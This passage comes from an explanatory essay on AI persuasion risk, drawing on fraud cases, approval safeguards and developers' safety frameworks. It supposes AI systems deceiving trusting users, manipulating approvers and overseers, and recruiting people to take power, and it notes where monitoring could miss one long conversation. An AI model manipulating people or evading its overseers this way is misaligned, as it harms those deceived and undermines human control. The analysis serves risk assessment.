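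Requiring several approvals is therefore an excellent safeguard against persuaders of human ability, but it weakens quickly against much better ones, and also if the AI can choose among many organisations. If 1,000 organisations each had three approvers, the chance of persuading all three in at least one organisation would be 0.1% at the original odds, and 54% if the odds of persuading each approver were ten times as high.

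All of this assumes that the approvers decide independently, and fraud shows how easily they don't. In business email fraud, an employee who believes that the boss has ordered a payment may vouch for it to the next approver. Suppose the first person has a 1% chance of complying, and each of the other two then trusts the request half the time. The chance that all three approve is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

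That is 2,500 times as high as with independent approvers. In the Arup fraud, the same scammers faked every colleague on the call. A senior insider can be even more useful to a scammer. Hanes, for example, was in charge of the people who should have stopped him. The number of approvers matters less than whether each one checks the facts separately and can safely say no.

### A whole population

Most frauds reach only a small part of a population. Even the four large mail scams had victims equal in number to only about half a percent of American adults. But fraud has occasionally drawn in most of a country's people. According to an account published by the International Monetary Fund, about two-thirds of Albanians put money into pyramid schemes in the 1990s, and the schemes' debts reached almost half of the country's annual output. When the schemes collapsed in 1997, the government fell and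 about 2,000 people died in the violence.

Early investors in the Albanian schemes received real money and their neighbours could see it, so the schemes didn't need to persuade each person individually. Albanians also had little experience of financial markets. The case supports the idea that a whole population can make a disastrous mistake together, but the main causes were visible payouts and imitation, as in the big store, rather than brilliant persuasion.

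An AI might also need to persuade very few people to change the result of a close election. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of voters switch, the margin changes by two percentage points. An AI that talked to a fifth of the electorate could do this by persuading 5% of them to switch. The experiments found larger effects on opinions about policies, but the participants were paid to have the conversation, and voters usually have firmer views about parties than about an unfamiliar policy.

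Opponents can also answer a public campaign, perhaps with AI of their own, whereas a romance scammer's victim often hears only one side. If both sides had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out, but not if one side had much better AI or controlled the assistant most people used.

It's also unclear how well results from one country apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. But they pooled people who talked to the AI with people who only read cards, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change an answer or spend a bonus, regardless of whether an AI is persuading them.

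### People who already trust an assistant

A scammer usually starts as a stranger, while many people already trust their AI assistant. The closest comparison is fraud by a trusted financial adviser, such as Bernard Madoff, whose clients saw steady profits on paper for years. Most research on fraud victims barely covers this kind of fraud. The pooled American surveys, for example, deliberately left out abuse by trusted people. The fraud evidence is therefore least reassuring about persuasion by an AI that people already trust.

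A hundred good answers about recipes and spreadsheets give someone a sensible reason to trust an assistant's next answer, but they don't show how the assistant would behave when it had something to gain by lying.

Following a competent adviser seems to be deference rather than persuasion, but deference may be more dangerous because the assistant doesn't have to pressure anyone or argue well. It could calmly give a wrong recommendation or leave an important fact out of a summary. Teaching people to recognise manipulative tactics wouldn't help them notice either problem, and unlike the quiz-takers who caught Claude misleading them, they wouldn't already know the right answer.

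Governments have survived untrustworthy human advisers, which is some reason for optimism. But a human adviser reaches a few decision-makers, who also hear from rivals, while the same AI model could advise thousands of them at once. This would undermine the rule of three approvals. If all three approvers ask the same assistant, and each follows its advice 90% of the time, the chance that they all approve what it recommends is

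0.9³ ≈ 73%

At least one approver would have to check the facts without using that assistant or anything it had written.

#### Chatbots and delusions

Since 2025, news reports have described people who, after long conversations with a chatbot, came to believe that they had made a historic discovery or that the chatbot was conscious and needed them. Some damaged their careers or marriages. These cases show that a chatbot can contribute to serious self-inflicted harm without offering money or making threats, so it matters how common such cases are.

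In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. But roughly 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so many of them might have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers about people they knew, and estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people a year develop such symptoms at least partly because of a chatbot. The estimate is rough because readers can't reliably diagnose their friends or tell what caused an illness.

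If a billion people use chatbots, those rates imply 10,000 to 100,000 cases a year. The rates are far too low to suggest that an AI could almost certainly control a chosen person, but an AI looking for any willing helper might need only one.

Nothing suggests that the chatbots in these cases had a plan, so a chatbot that set out to influence people might affect more of them. But the chatbots seem mostly to have encouraged ideas that users already found attractive. Leading someone to a goal chosen in advance is harder, and friends and colleagues often notice when a person becomes deluded. The cases are better evidence about vulnerable people than about a careful official with alert colleagues.

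### Beyond the human range

All the scammers in the records are human, so their skill may cover only a narrow part of the possible range. How much this matters depends on how far persuasive skill can exceed the human level. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Persuasion may also have a fairly low limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Cult leaders don't settle how persuasive talk alone can be, since the most notorious ones also used isolation, group pressure and sometimes drugs.

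The experiments with AI are the best evidence here, because some of the models exceeded the human range of persuasiveness. Persuasiveness rose gradually with model size, and when the models had to write at human speed, their lead over coached debaters disappeared. So there is no sign of a sudden jump just above the best humans. These results are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than the ones tested.

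A more serious objection is that AI could combine memory, patience and personal data in a way no human does. Researchers have found modest effects when they measured something close to each of these. Personal details made phishing emails more effective but hardly affected political opinions, and constant attention may explain the AI's success in the week-long texting experiment. Nobody has tested all three together over several months with real money at stake. If each tripled the odds of compliance and the effects multiplied, the odds would be 27 times as high, and a 1% chance would become 21%. If the three worked mostly in the same way, such as by building trust, the gain would be much smaller.

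An AI might also build a simulation of a person, try thousands of arguments on it and use the best one. The model that researchers trained to pick the most persuasive reply was a crude version of this, but it predicted the reactions of people in general, not of one particular person. A good simulation would have to include the temporary circumstances that seem to matter so much in fraud. An assistant that reads its user's email and calendar would have information about many of these.

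#### Would slight superiority be enough?

Some people argue that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than the best humans, since human politicians have taken over whole countries. It could befriend a few talented people, get them to trust each other, and help them gain influence. It could also back many ambitious people at once and drop those who failed. The heads of AI companies would be obvious targets because they already want to believe that their systems are safe.

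Sceptics reply that successful dictators were also lucky, and that we rarely hear about the many people with similar ambitions who failed. Rivals notice someone gaining power and resist them. Until robots can do most physical work, the AI would depend on people to keep its computers running, so its position might be similar to that of a powerful human leader.

An AI could partly overcome bad luck by backing many people. If each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking power, backing 100 of them would give about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. But they would be competing with each other, and if one of them exposed the AI, the others would be in trouble too.

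Evidence from fraud supports the first step of this argument much better than the later ones. Ordinary scammers already find strangers who will trust them for months, so a slightly better persuader could surely find some helpers. But a scam only has to last until the victim pays, while a political movement has to keep thousands of people cooperating for years as its opponents try to expose it. Fraud doesn't test that. A slight advantage is also clearly not enough to persuade three independent approvers, since tripling the odds of persuading each one still leaves only a 1 in 39,000 chance of persuading all three.

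### Safety frameworks and the EU code

AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they list the dangerous abilities they test for and explain what they will do if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three areas and dropped persuasion. According to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

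OpenAI's explanation was partly that it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company should at least have kept persuasion as a research subject. The objection seems reasonable, because a rule for customers doesn't stop a model from manipulating people for its own purposes.

The EU's code of practice has since put manipulation back on the list of risks for AI developers to assess. The code is a voluntary way for them to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe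 or do, by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

That definition covers persuasion aimed at the whole population or at a chosen person in a key post. It also mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, which fits the case of a trusted assistant. It fits the search for any willing helper less well, since the helper may be neither powerful nor part of a large campaign. However, the code's separate category for loss of control includes deception and power-seeking.

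Under the code, developers should also show that their test results are informative about behaviour outside the test. This is especially difficult for manipulation, since ethical tests have to use small stakes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation again. But it calls its approach exploratory and sets no danger levels for manipulation, though it sets three for cyberattacks. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring could well catch an influence campaign, which needs thousands of similar conversations. It is less likely to catch one long, friendly conversation with an official, since a commercial filter that caught nearly all the simulated tax scams missed nearly all the romance-baiting.

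Google DeepMind added a danger level for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. The framework describes this level as exploratory and doesn't define how large a change counts as substantial.

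Google recommends the same protection against theft for a model that could be used for harmful manipulation as for one that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive protection because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The fraud evidence only partly supports that argument. Warnings and training helped people very little, so the argument depends on other defences, such as blocked payments and independent checks. Google also classes manipulation as misuse by people, and deals separately with models that might undermine human control.

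Anthropic assesses manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law and other regulations. The company's voluntary safety policy has no separate threshold for manipulation, but it does cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which could include an AI that manipulates the people overseeing it.

Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the work behind its danger level. In that study, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. A developer therefore can't measure this danger just by counting tactics in a model's replies. It has to test whether people take the action the model is promoting. For scenarios that depend on several approvers, it also has to test whether a second person who checks the facts separately still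 refuses.
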